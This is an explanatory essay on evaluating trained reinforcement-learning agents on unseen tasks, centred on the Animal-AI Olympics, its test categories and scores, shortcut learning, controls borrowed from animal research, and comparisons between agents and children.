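# Testing trained agents on unseen cognitive tasks in simulated environments

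## What it means to test an agent on tasks it was not trained on

An agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Suppose an agent has learned, in a simulated arena, to reach green food that it can see. An experimenter puts the food behind a wall, so that only the top of it shows, and starts the agent on the other side. To get the food, the agent must first move away from it, which it never had to do in training. If it goes round the wall, it learned something more useful than steering towards green. If it presses against the wall until time runs out, steering towards green may be all it learned, and the experimenter could not have told this from its high training score.

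Comparative psychologists call this a detour task and have given it to dingoes and other animals. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) gave it to a short hand-written program that compares the colours in the left and right halves of its view and moves towards food. The program passed 72.5% of the tests in simple Y-shaped mazes and none of the detour tests. It had no training and could only steer, so its scores measure how well a colour rule alone works on each kind of test.

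Agents that learn are harder to understand than hand-programmed ones, because nobody wrote down the rule they follow. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identifies poor generalisation to environments unlike those used in training as the main reason such systems still struggle in real-world use. Tests on unseen tasks are one way to find out what rule an agent follows and whether it has a capability, meaning a stable property that predicts its success on new tests.

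### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase the reward it collects. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena in which the simulator sends the agent an image from its camera and its current speed. The agent then chooses whether to push forward, push backward or do neither, and whether to turn right, turn left or not turn. The simulator computes the resulting motion and returns a new image and a reward. Food gives a positive reward. Each step also subtracts 1/T from the reward, where T is the number of steps in the episode (one run from start to finish), so the agent earns more by reaching food quickly.

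An agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. This loop often continues for millions of steps. The algorithm uses only the rewards, so it can't distinguish between two policies that collect the same reward, even if only one does what the designer intended.

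A task is a problem with a fixed goal and structure, such as reaching food behind a barrier. A configuration is one exact set-up of a task: which objects are present, their positions, sizes and colours, the agent's starting position and the time limit. Variants are configurations of the same task that differ only in details meant not to matter, such as whether the wall is grey or brown. Designers usually write rules that generate training configurations from random numbers (procedural generation) rather than building each one by hand. The training distribution is the range of configurations these rules produce and how often each one comes up.

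### Average return and the generalisation gap

The return of a policy in one configuration is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Averaging over a distribution of configurations gives the usual measure of performance. Write π for the policy, c for a configuration, p for the distribution and R(π, c) for the return:

$$J(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[R(\pi, c)]$$

The generalisation gap is the average return on training configurations minus the average return on held-out ones:

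$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, p_{\text{test}})$$

Both definitions follow Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who call a configuration a "context".

In an example with invented numbers, food is worth 1 and nothing else counts. In training, the food lies straight ahead in half the configurations and off to one side in the other half. The agent reaches it in 98% of attempts when it is straight ahead and 92% when it is to one side, so J(π, p_train) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.95. In the test, a short wall hides the food half the time and a long wall hides it the other half. The agent succeeds in 40% of attempts with the short wall and 10% with the long wall, so J(π, p_test) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. The gap between training and test is 0.70.

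The gap of 0.70 should be read alongside the scores themselves. An agent that moves at random and finds the food one time in ten in both settings has a gap of 0 but no ability. A second trained agent that scores 0.60 in training and 0.45 in the test has a gap of only 0.15, and it does better behind walls than the first agent despite a much lower training score. Walls also make routes longer, so some of the 0.70 would be there for any agent. If an agent trained directly on the walled configurations reached only 0.80, then 0.15 of the gap would reflect harder configurations and the remaining 0.55 would reflect the lack of training on them. Few experimenters run that extra agent, although the size of a gap is hard to interpret without it.

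Kirk and colleagues give similar warnings and recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They consider the gap useful when assurance matters more than average performance, because a policy with a small gap is less likely to surprise its users after training.

### Five distances between training and test

How much we can learn from a test score depends on how far the test is from the agent's training. There is no agreed unit for this distance, but it is useful to distinguish five distances.

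The test closest to training gives the agent the same configuration it trained on. Reinforcement learning researchers long reported results this way, usually without any other test, for example on old Atari games. A pass shows that training worked, but the agent could pass by memorising a sequence of moves. A failure suggests that training never succeeded, or that the policy is so fragile that small random differences between runs make it fail.

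An agent cannot solve a new variant of a trained task by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. In the open arena, for example, the food is in a spot the agent has not met before, though the same rules produced that spot and the training configurations. An agent that fails has overfitted, meaning that it has learned particular configurations instead of anything they share. An agent that passes has learned something they share, although this may be as simple as a colour.

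Tests further from the training tasks use values or combinations of values that the experimenter withheld from training. Testing inside the trained limits is called interpolation, and testing outside them is called extrapolation. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 (interpolation) and 2.0 (extrapolation). A test can also combine values that the agent has seen only separately, such as a long wall and a distant start. Passing is decent evidence that the agent handles the two elements separately. The interpretation of a failure depends on the training set. If long walls always came with near starts, the agent had no chance to learn that the two can vary independently, and the failure may reflect the training data more than the learning method.

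A new task can combine familiar objects, such as food behind a wall for an agent that has encountered both but has never had to go round a wall to reach food. Passing is stronger evidence of ability than passing a practised task, because the agent cannot be repeating a solution it learned in training. Passing several such tasks is stronger evidence still. Failures are difficult to interpret, because the agent may be unable to plan a route or may not recognise food when it can see only the top of it.

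The last step away from training is a new environment, with different graphics, physics, controls or rules. If the agent succeeds there, what it learned does not depend on one simulator. Failure is the least informative result, because any one of those changes could have caused it. Robots trained in simulation often do worse in the real world because it differs from the simulator in such ways. Varying the colours, textures and lighting more during training narrows the gap considerably.

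For example, Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on randomised 2×2 mazes and another in arenas with no mazes but an increasing number of randomly placed walls. They then tested both agents on four kinds of maze, from most to least similar to the 2×2 kind. The figures are success rates.

| Training | 2×2 maze | 3×3 maze | Scrambled maze | Circular maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2×2 mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
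| Randomly placed walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The maze-trained agent lost 58 points between the first column and the last. Beyret and colleagues stress that the other agent, which had not trained on any mazes, lost far less, and they take this as a sign that training on one narrow type of maze limits transfer. That seems right but incomplete. The maze-trained agent still did at least as well as the other on every maze, and the other agent also fell to 39% on the circular maze, which suggests that circular mazes are simply hard. Each row also shows a single agent, picked as the best of its group, so the two-point differences at the right of the table are weak evidence.

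### Zero-shot tests and tests with practice

A test is zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the test task and no data from it. Kirk and colleagues still count a test as zero-shot if a policy with memory adapts within a single episode. For example, an agent that bumps into the wall, remembers this and tries the other side has passed zero-shot, but not if it needed five earlier episodes behind the same wall.

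Tests that allow practice measure how quickly an agent learns, which is useful to know but differs from how well it handles an unseen task. Practice also makes the test task more familiar. After a few hundred episodes of further training on layouts with walls, the detour task has become a trained task, and a new wall is only a variant of it. Crosby and colleagues criticise many AI tests because several rounds on the same task, or on slight variations of it, give an agent the chance to find a way to score without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

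The term "zero-shot" does not indicate how much the test task differs from the training tasks. It applies whether the food is in a new position or the agent is in an entirely new simulator.

### Why a test from the training distribution cannot expose a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue or habit that earns reward in training without the ability the task was meant to require. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes appear rather than what they look like.

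At least three rules fit the training pictures: judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit any number of new pictures made in the same way. Much the same argument applies to agents. A policy that steers towards green and a policy that finds a route to the food take the same actions in an open arena, so they have the same return in every configuration the training distribution can produce, and J(π, p_train) is equal for both. Testing on a million new open-arena configurations would estimate this value very precisely but would not help distinguish the two policies.

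Including a few walls in the training distribution helps only a little. If one configuration in a hundred has a wall, the steering policy loses at most a hundredth of the achievable return, so training puts little pressure on the policy to change. The loss is hard to notice in an average score of 0.98 or 0.99, but results broken down by configuration would show it.

To separate the policies, the experimenter needs configurations where they act differently, and these have to come from outside the training distribution or from parts of it that are rarely sampled. Out-of-distribution testing uses configurations or tasks that the training distribution does not produce. Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test: the shift away from training should be clear, the test should have a well-defined intended solution (which excludes, for example, testing an image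 classifier on white noise), and most current models should struggle with it. The third condition holds only for a time, because a test stops separating systems once they all pass it.

An agent can fail such a test even when its policy generalises. The steering policy generalises to every green object in every arena, which is why the agent runs into the wall.

### What animal research contributes

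Psychologists who test animals ran into the same trouble more than a century ago. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. She thinks such control experiments are perhaps the most important thing AI evaluation could borrow, and that the field largely neglects them.

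The first rule experimenters took from such cases is to control for irrelevant cues. If rats can follow an odour trail through a maze, the maze does not test their memory. In a simulated arena, a similar cue might be a wall colour that appears only when the food is on the left. The experimenter removes the cue or varies it independently of where the food is.

Researchers can dispute such controls too. In 2007 a group showed infants one puppet helping a climber up a hill and another pushing it down, and reported that the infants then reached for the helper. Five years later another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they changed which scenes included the bounce, the infants chose the puppet from the scenes that had it. The first group's lead author replied that the new scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In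 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of back-and-forth is routine in psychology but rare in AI.

The second rule is to test each ability in several set-ups that need different movements. An agent that habitually turns left at walls passes every detour test in which the shorter way round is on the left. If the shorter way is on the right in half the configurations and the time limit is tight, the agent's score drops to 50%. Varying the length and angle of the walls as well makes it hard for any fixed sequence of moves to do well in all the configurations.

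Experimenters also record the animal's first encounter with a new apparatus, for the reason given earlier about practice. Beyret and colleagues note that training an animal on similar mazes would count as a flaw in a navigation experiment, although such training was standard in reinforcement learning when they wrote.

The remaining rule, checking prerequisite skills, matters even more for agents than for animals. A rat can already move, see obstacles and get hungry, but an agent may lack any of the equivalents. A detour test therefore needs simpler tests beside it, with food in the open, food next to a wall, and food with only its top showing. If the agent fails one of these, its failure at the detour is only weak evidence that it can't plan.

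*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes how a mistake of this kind misled early research on dogs. Researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs searched badly, and the researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, which were tracking it instead of the reward. Tests using other methods suggest that dogs do have the ability. Language models have a similar problem with arithmetic. They process text in chunks that can merge several digits into one unit, and they do much better on large sums when the chunking interferes less.

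This is in tension with Morgan's Canon, an old maxim of animal psychology that Geirhos and colleagues adapt for machine learning. They advise against crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its behaviour well enough. The maxim is a sound default for interpreting passes, but it does not justify treating every failure as a missing ability. The dogs, for example, failed a test that also required them to ignore the container.

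## The Animal-AI Olympics: hidden tests taken from animal research

The Animal-AI Olympics ran from July to November 2019. Around 60 teams trained agents in a simulated arena and sent them to a private server, which ran each agent on tests the teams had never seen. The organisers, from Imperial College London, Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, took most of the tests from experiments on animals. They kept the tests secret partly so that the agents could be compared with animals. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) explained that an animal does not know its task in advance, so the teams would not know theirs either.

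### The arena and its configuration files

The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side. The agent is a ball one unit across that can roll, turn, push things and climb slopes, but cannot jump or grip. During the competition its camera image was 84 by 84 pixels. Beyret and colleagues gave experimenters seven classes of object to put in the arena: walls, ramps, cylinders that work as tunnels, boxes, L- and U-shaped blocks, coloured balls, and coloured zones on the floor. Walls and cylinders can be transparent. Experimenters can also switch off the lights, which turns the agent's image black.

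Touching a green ball adds its diameter, between 1 and 5, to the agent's reward and ends the episode. A gold ball gives the same reward for its size, but the episode continues if there is other food to collect. Touching a red ball subtracts its diameter and ends the episode. Red zones on the floor subtract 1 and also end the episode, while in orange zones the time penalty per step is about ten times the normal one.

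An agent passes a test if its total reward at the end is above that test's pass mark. Crosby and colleagues generally set the mark so that an agent had to collect as much food as it could in the time allowed. Suppose a test lasts up to 500 steps, and each step reduces the reward by 1/500 = 0.002. A green ball of size 1 lies close to the agent, and a gold ball of size 2 is rolling slowly towards it. An agent that grabs the green ball after 50 steps ends with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that waits, takes the gold ball and then reaches the green one at step 300 ends with 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. With a pass mark of 2, only the second agent passes, but its score doesn't show whether it waited because it expected the gold ball or because it was slow to notice the green one.

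A short text file sets the layout of the arena. It lists the objects and gives each one a position, a rotation, a size and sometimes a colour. Writing −1 instead of a number makes the simulator draw that value at random, so one file can produce thousands of training configurations. For example, one file that Beyret and colleagues published puts three walls at fixed distances across the arena, each at a random position from left to right, with food beyond them.

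The simulator sometimes leaves out objects that the file lists. If an object's random position overlaps something already in place, the simulator tries another position, and after 20 failed attempts it omits the new object. Objects near the end of a long list are left out more often. A team that listed its ramps last in crowded arenas would have trained its agent on fewer ramps than it thought.

### 900 configurations from 300 tasks

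The test set has 300 tasks with three variants each, for a total of 900 configurations. The tasks use the same seven classes of object as the training arena, so the agents faced new combinations of familiar objects. The competition sorted the tasks into ten categories of 30. Crosby and colleagues later regrouped the same configurations into twelve categories that correspond more closely to particular animal experiments. Some later work uses the original ten and calls them levels.

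The introductory category, the largest of the twelve, tests single elements such as reaching food in the open or steering around red zones. In a Y-maze, the agent chooses between two branches and can usually see into both. Radial mazes have several arms around a centre, and an agent without memory wastes time returning to arms it has already searched. Spatial elimination tests hide the food so that the agent can work out where it is by ruling out everywhere else. Delayed gratification tests work like the gold ball example above. In numerosity tests, the agent starts on a raised platform and rolls off into one of several compartments with different amounts of food. It can't climb back, so it gets only one choice.

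Two categories have no direct counterpart in animal research. The weak generalisation category repeats earlier tasks with different colours or an unusual element, such as a wall used as a roof. The internal models category repeats earlier tasks with the lights going off, either at intervals or permanently.

In one detour test, food sits inside a transparent cylinder that lies across the agent's path. An agent that heads straight for the food hits the side of the cylinder. It has to turn away and go around to enter through an open end. Animals that fail this test often cannot suppress the urge to go straight to the food, but an agent can also fail because it never learned that transparent surfaces are solid.

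In an object-permanence test, the food starts in view and then moves out of sight, for example behind a wall. The agent's image then looks the same as if there had never been any food. A policy that depends only on the current image has no information about where the food is, so the agent needs either some memory of where it went or a habit of searching behind things. Experimenters who test chicks sometimes use two screens, one of them too small to hide the object, to see whether the chick goes to the screen large enough to hide it. Chicks only a few days old can keep track of hidden objects in this sense.

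Crosby and colleagues adapted the tool-use tests from experiments in which animals pull strings, use boxes to get out-of-reach food, or move food through a tube containing a trap. Their agent can only push objects. Suppose the food lies in a gap too narrow for the agent, with one end of an L-shaped block behind it. The agent has to turn away from the food, find the block's free end, push it in the direction that sweeps the food out, and then collect the food. It receives no reward until then, and one push in the wrong direction may put the food out of reach for the rest of the episode.

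### What the teams knew

Teams had the complete simulator and could train on any configurations they liked. The Animal-AI Olympics instructions for entrants described the ten test categories and included sample files for the first seven, with a warning that an agent could solve every sample perfectly and still fail tests in the same category. The last three categories (object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning) had no samples. Under AnimalAI's *Submission* guide, a team could make one valid submission a day. The server then ran the agent on 300 tests, gave it the step limit (250, 500 or 1000) at the start of each, and stopped after 80 minutes.

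After each submission, teams received a score for each category as well as the number of tests passed, though Crosby and colleagues mention only the latter. The competition's instructions listed the category scores as part of the feedback, and *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020), a page by the sponsor GoodAI, confirms that teams saw them. A team therefore learned ten numbers a day about the hidden tests, for up to four months.

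This feedback could have raised scores without making any agent better. Suppose a team submits 100 equally good agents, each with a 40% chance of passing any given test. Their scores will average 120 out of 300, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. The best of the 100 will score around 141 by luck alone, seven percentage points above its true ability. The real effect was probably much smaller, because most agents pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones almost every time, so luck changes their scores less. The final evaluation also used three variants of each task. If the original 300 configurations made up a third of the final set, and luck on one variant did not carry over to the other two, only about a third of the gain would have remained.

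Category scores can more usefully show a team that it is working on the right thing, such as when its avoidance score rises after it adds red balls to its training files. They still don't reveal the layout of any test. A team could have learned more by submitting an agent that moves only if its first image contains pink, the colour of ramps. The number of passes in each category would then give a lower limit on how many tests start with a ramp in view. At one submission a day, this would have been slow, and each probe would have used up a chance to test a real agent.

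The results suggest that tuning did not help any entrant much. The top four agents passed about 40% of the tests at the half-way point, according to Beyret and colleagues, and by the end even the best agents failed most of the harder categories. Tuning may have added a few points in the easier categories, but it cannot explain the low scores, since it would have raised them.

### The scores

The baseline in the table below is the hand-written colour program, which also steers away from red. "Highest" is the best score any agent achieved in that category. "Mean" is the average score of the agents whose total score beat the baseline's.

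| Category | Configurations | Baseline | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detour tasks | 45 | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4% | 51.9% | 30.5% |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
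| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Weak generalisation | 90 | 26.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| Internal models | 90 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

The "highest" column gives the best score any agent got on each type of test, so it combines results from different agents. According to the results site of the Animal-AI Olympics, a team called cso had the best score on Y-mazes, DeepFox on spatial elimination, ironbar on object permanence, and the overall winner, Trrrrr, on weak generalisation and internal models. An imaginary agent with every score in the column would have passed only about 440 of the 900 configurations, or 49%.

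The mean column also overstates how well the agents did overall, because it leaves out every agent that did worse than the baseline. Even so, when the categories are weighted by size, the average agent in this selected group passed about 313 of the 900 configurations, and the baseline passed about 255. Months of work on training therefore added an average of 58 passes, mostly in radial mazes, internal models, detours, weak generalisation and object permanence. In three categories the mean was lower than the baseline, by ten points in support and gravity and by tiny amounts in numerosity and delayed gratification.

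The 8% score in the object-permanence row may partly reflect trouble getting around obstacles, as well as failure to remember hidden food. The results site breaks the scores down further. The ten best teams averaged 71% on simple tests with one piece of moving food, so their agents could usually follow food that stayed in view. But they averaged only 53% on introductory tests with an obstacle in the way, 12% on detours around a barrier, and 9% on object permanence. An agent that cannot get round a wall to food will also fail when the food has rolled behind the wall, whether or not it remembers where the food went. We can conclude from the low score that these agents could not do what the tests asked, but not how much of the failure was due to memory.

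Tool use has the same difficulty. The ten best teams averaged 9% on tests that required a ramp, 13% on tests that required pushing a box out of the way, and 2% on the harder tool tests. Agents that rarely managed to move one box had little chance of choosing the right tool from several. The lack of sample files may also have lowered scores on the harder tool tests, which all came from a category without samples. But the categories without samples were also meant to be among the hardest, so the effect of missing samples can't be separated from the difficulty of the tests.

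### How the winner trained its agent

Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network. Denys Makoviichuk, who won under the name Trrrrr, built his agent from standard parts. One network processed the camera image and passed its output to a memory layer, which carried information from one step to the next. He trained it with PPO, a common method that limits how much each batch of experience can change the policy.

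His work between training runs was less standard. He designed training configurations by hand and randomised some of their values. After training an agent on them, he ran it on a separate set of tests he had built and studied how it behaved. He then changed the configurations, the algorithm or the rewards to correct the problems he had found, and trained again. In one case he added a small reward for upward movement. The agent began to seek out ramps, which helped in tests where it could only reach the food by climbing one.

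With this method, Makoviichuk relied on the private server's scores less than one might expect, because only his own tests could show him why an agent failed. He also did much of the generalising himself. He knew the categories and the objects, guessed what the organisers might have built from them, and trained the agent on his guesses. Where he guessed well, a hidden test may have been little more than a new variant of something the agent had practised. The secrecy of the tests guarantees that nobody trained on the exact configurations, but how much the tests differed from an agent's training depends on the files each team wrote for itself.

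The reward for upward movement illustrates this problem. An agent that climbs because it is rewarded for climbing will often pass ramp tests, but it will also climb ramps that lead nowhere. Distinguishing it from an agent that climbs to reach food would take a test with a useless ramp and food on the floor. Even with this reward, Trrrrr scored lower on the ramp tests than ironbar, which had the highest score, 10 out of 27.

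Beyret and colleagues conclude more broadly that if a team using PPO outscores a team using a different algorithm and different training files, the result does not show that PPO is better. The competition compared combinations of algorithm and training configurations, so it could identify the best combination but not whether the algorithm or the configurations accounted for its score.

### Support and gravity

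The support-and-gravity tests involve food that falls or rests on other objects. They are meant to measure whether an agent can predict where the food will end up. In the animal version, the experimenter drops food into a sloping pipe that carries it to one side, but many animals search directly below where it was dropped.

The hand-written program passed 11 of the 27 configurations in this category. Two teams shared the best score of 12, and the agents that beat the program overall averaged a little over 8 here. The program does not model gravity or store even its last image, so gravity is unlikely to be what held the trained agents back.

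Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and saw that many did not react to food in the upper half of the image. They suggest that the agents had trained mostly with food on the ground and so had never learned to connect food higher up with reward. This is plausible given how such networks usually work. The first layers detect a patch of green anywhere in the image, but later layers often have separate connections for each part of the image. If green never appears near the top during training, training does not usefully adjust the connections for that part. The hand-written program only compares colour totals on the left and right, so a green pixel at the top counts as much as one at the bottom.

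The scores alone would be weak evidence for this, because nine tasks with three variants each is a small sample. If we treat the 27 configurations as independent draws from a larger pool of similar tests, the baseline's 40.7% has a standard error of about 9.5 points, roughly the size of the gap. Averaging over many agents does not help much, because they all took the same 27 tests. The explanation is credible because the organisers watched the agents ignore food that was in plain view.

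They do not report running the experiment that would have settled this. It would compare pairs of configurations with the same food at two heights, in arenas where the agent does not have to predict any movement. If agents approached the low food and ignored the high food, that would confirm the blind spot. A second experiment could retrain an agent with food at random heights and measure how much its support-and-gravity score rose. Neither would take much work, since height is one number in the configuration file. Without these experiments, it is hard to say whether the agents would have understood the sloping pipe once they could see the food.

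The failure also shows how teams can overlook a gap in their training files. Anyone writing a file of random positions would naturally scatter the food across the floor and consider the result varied. The agents met food in thousands of places, at almost every distance and angle, but nearly all of it was at the same height, so no test drawn from those files could have shown the problem.

### What three variants add

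The original plan was to count a task as passed only if the agent passed all three of its variants, for a total score out of 300. The published table counts each variant separately. The two methods can give very different results for the same agents.

In an invented example, two agents take 100 tasks with three variants each. The first agent passes all three variants of 50 tasks and no variant of the other 50. The second passes two variants of 50 tasks and one variant of the other 50. Both score 50% if we count configurations, because each passes 150 of 300. If we count only tasks where the agent passes all three variants, the first agent scores 50% and the second scores 0%.

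The first agent has probably learned something that works for 50 of the tasks. If the second agent had a 50% chance of passing each configuration, it would pass all three variants of a task one time in eight, or about 12 times in 100 tasks. It never did, which suggests a fixed habit. For example, an agent that always turns left would produce this record if every task had the food on the left in one or two of its variants and on the right in the rest. An average over configurations would not show this pattern.

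Three variants are too few to rule out guessing, however. In a test with two options, an agent that guesses passes all three variants of about one task in eight, so doing this on a few Y-mazes doesn't show that an agent is doing more than guessing. With ten variants, the figure would be about one in a thousand. The strict count also lowers the scores of agents that fail only occasionally. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time passes all three variants only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). It makes sense to report both counts.

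Variants also test only the differences that the designer thought of, and the instructions to entrants described these as minor perturbations.

Crosby and colleagues report that the best agents reliably solved all variants of a task only in the introductory category and in mazes. The clearest case is the T-maze, where the agent cannot see both arms at once. Three agents, including Trrrrr, passed all nine T-maze configurations (three tasks with three variants each). This is a narrow success, but an agent that always turned the same way would have failed if the food changed sides.

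### Measuring generality

Two agents can have the same average score even if one does moderately well in every category and the other does very well in only a few. Crosby and colleagues measured this difference by the standard deviation of each agent's category scores, excluding the introductory category. Among agents with the same average, they called those with a lower standard deviation more general.

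The spread has a maximum that depends on the average. Write $x_i$ for the score in category $i$, as a number between 0 and 1, $n$ for the number of categories and $m$ for the average score. No score is greater than 1, so $x_i^2$ is never greater than $x_i$, and therefore

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2 - m^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

If the average score is m, the standard deviation σ can be at most √(m(1−m)), and it reaches this value only if every score is 0 or 1. Suppose an agent averages 0.4 across five categories. If it scores 0.4 in all five, σ is 0. If it scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, σ is 0.28. If it has two perfect scores and three zeros, σ is 0.49, the maximum for this average.

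Crosby and colleagues plotted the spread of each agent's scores against their average. A curve showed the maximum possible spread for each average, and a diagonal line represented a fairly general agent. Only the two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, were on the general side of the line, though the hand-written program was very close to it. Outside the introductory category, the program's scores in the table average 0.23, with a spread of 0.22 out of a possible 0.42.

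A program with one rule comes out as nearly general, which should worry us. This happens partly because the categories are not equally hard. Agents in the selected group averaged 76% on Y-mazes and 3% on tool use, so nearly any agent will have a large spread, mostly because of the tests. Guessing also succeeds much more often in some categories than in others. An agent with no ability can have a spread close to 0 because it fails everything, so the measure is only meaningful for comparing agents with similar averages. The two leaders' low spread was not a by-product of their high averages. The maximum possible spread rises until the average reaches 0.5, and both leaders were below that, so their maximum was higher than the other agents'. Their low spread is therefore some evidence that they had broader abilities as well as higher averages.

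*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), a later analysis, uses features of each configuration instead of category averages. It selects simple tests from the competition and estimates an agent's navigation and visual abilities from its passes and failures. If an agent's success depends mainly on the food's size and much less on its distance, the method rates its navigation above its vision. This comes closer to explaining a failure than a category score does. But Trrrrr and ironbar passed about 99% of the selected tests, so their results show only that both abilities were high enough for tests this simple.

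### After the tests became public

After the competition, the organisers published all 900 configurations on a website where anyone could play them and watch the agents' attempts. Crosby and colleagues acknowledged that the tests were no longer hidden and said they were adding a new hidden set with unseen variations.

It is unclear whether anyone ever used a second hidden set. A second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023, since revised), describes the original tests as "(initially) held-out" and lists the experiments that now come with the arena. These include the 900 original configurations, over 12,000 for object permanence, over 5,000 about what agents can do with different objects, and more than 260,000 basic ones. All are open, and the list does not mention another hidden set.

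Once the tests were published, other researchers could check the pass marks, repeat the runs and look for flaws like the one in support and gravity. But a score from after publication means little unless we know what the agent trained on, and Beyret and colleagues had asked in advance that anyone using the released tests disclose this. Researchers have since used the arena to compare agents with children, train a newer algorithm called Dreamer-v3 and test language models, and we need to know what the agents or models trained on in all of that work too.

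Changing a few positions in the published files is an easy way to make new variants, which would reveal whether an agent had memorised the originals. But the variants can't ensure that the type of task is new to the agent, because a developer who has seen the cylinder test can train an agent on a thousand versions of it.

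## Children and later agents on the Animal-AI tests

The agents in the 2019 competition failed most of the harder tests, but the tests may have been unreasonable. A problem that a crow solves with a real stick may be nearly impossible for an agent shaped like a rolling ball with a narrow view. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for children and compared the children's scores with those of competition agents. At least six children solved each task, so none of the 40 was impossible.

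### How the comparison worked

The researchers randomly chose four tasks that would run in a web browser from each of the competition's ten original levels, and used one random variant of each task. The children were aged 6 to 10 and played at home. They watched a two-minute video about the rules, practised in tutorial rounds for as long as they liked, and then played the levels in order.

The main measure was accuracy, the share of a task's maximum points that a player collected. Points decrease over time, so accuracy depends on speed as well as success. The 52 children in the final sample averaged 0.605 and the 30 agents averaged 0.341. The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, both scored about 0.49, which puts them at the 22nd percentile of the children.

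Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues excluded any agent or child who failed two of the four tasks on level 1, where food lies in an open arena. This removed 24 of the 54 agents with complete results but only 7 of the 59 children who finished all 40 tasks. The exclusions therefore raised the agents' average more than the children's, yet the children still scored much higher. But the researchers had data from 107 children, 48 of whom never finished. If the children who gave up tended to find the game harder, the remaining children were also better than average.

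Children also had twice as long as the agents for each task, because five adults in a pilot could not solve several tasks within the agents' time limits while they were still learning the controls. The extra time was fair, since the agents had done all their learning beforehand (Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps), but it makes the scores harder to compare. The penalty for each step normally depends on the time limit. If an agent with a limit of 250 steps reaches food worth 1 after 100 steps, it ends with 0.6. If doubling the limit also halved the penalty, a child who took the same 100 steps would end with 0.8.

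Because the levels came in a fixed order, the children had already practised on 28 related tasks by level 8. They could learn from this practice and score higher, while an agent's policy stayed the same throughout. The children may also have grown tired or bored, which could have lowered their later scores. Their average scores fell steeply over the levels (a rank correlation of −0.82), and the researchers interpret such a pattern as a possible sign of a general ability that harder tasks strain. However, the effects of difficulty and fatigue can't be separated when the levels are given in only one order.

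The researchers also could not see whether a parent or an older sibling was helping. They found no reliable effect of age, but each age group had only 7 to 16 children. The published summary also probably contains a copying error, because it lists the same mean, median and standard deviation, to four decimals, for six-year-olds and eight-year-olds. Children who often played joystick-controlled games tended to fall into a different cluster of scores from the rest, so the test partly measures practice with games.

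These problems make the exact size of the gap unreliable, but I don't expect them to explain all of it. Both of the best agents ran into a transparent barrier with food behind it and kept pushing forward, so doubling the time limit would not have helped them.

### Which levels separated children from agents

The table gives, for each level, the chance that a randomly chosen agent scored higher than a randomly chosen child, with ties counted as half. Groups that performed equally well would give 50%. The last column shows whether any agent's mean accuracy over the level's four tasks reached their mean pass mark.

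| Level | Agent beats child | Any agent passed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | 35% | yes |
| 2. Preferences | 43% | yes |
| 3. Static obstacles | 3% | no |
| 4. Avoidance | 17% | yes |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | 13% | yes |
| 6. Generalisation | 10% | no |
| 7. Internal modelling | 19% | yes |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | 5% | no |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | 14% | no |
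| 10. Causal reasoning | 25% | no |

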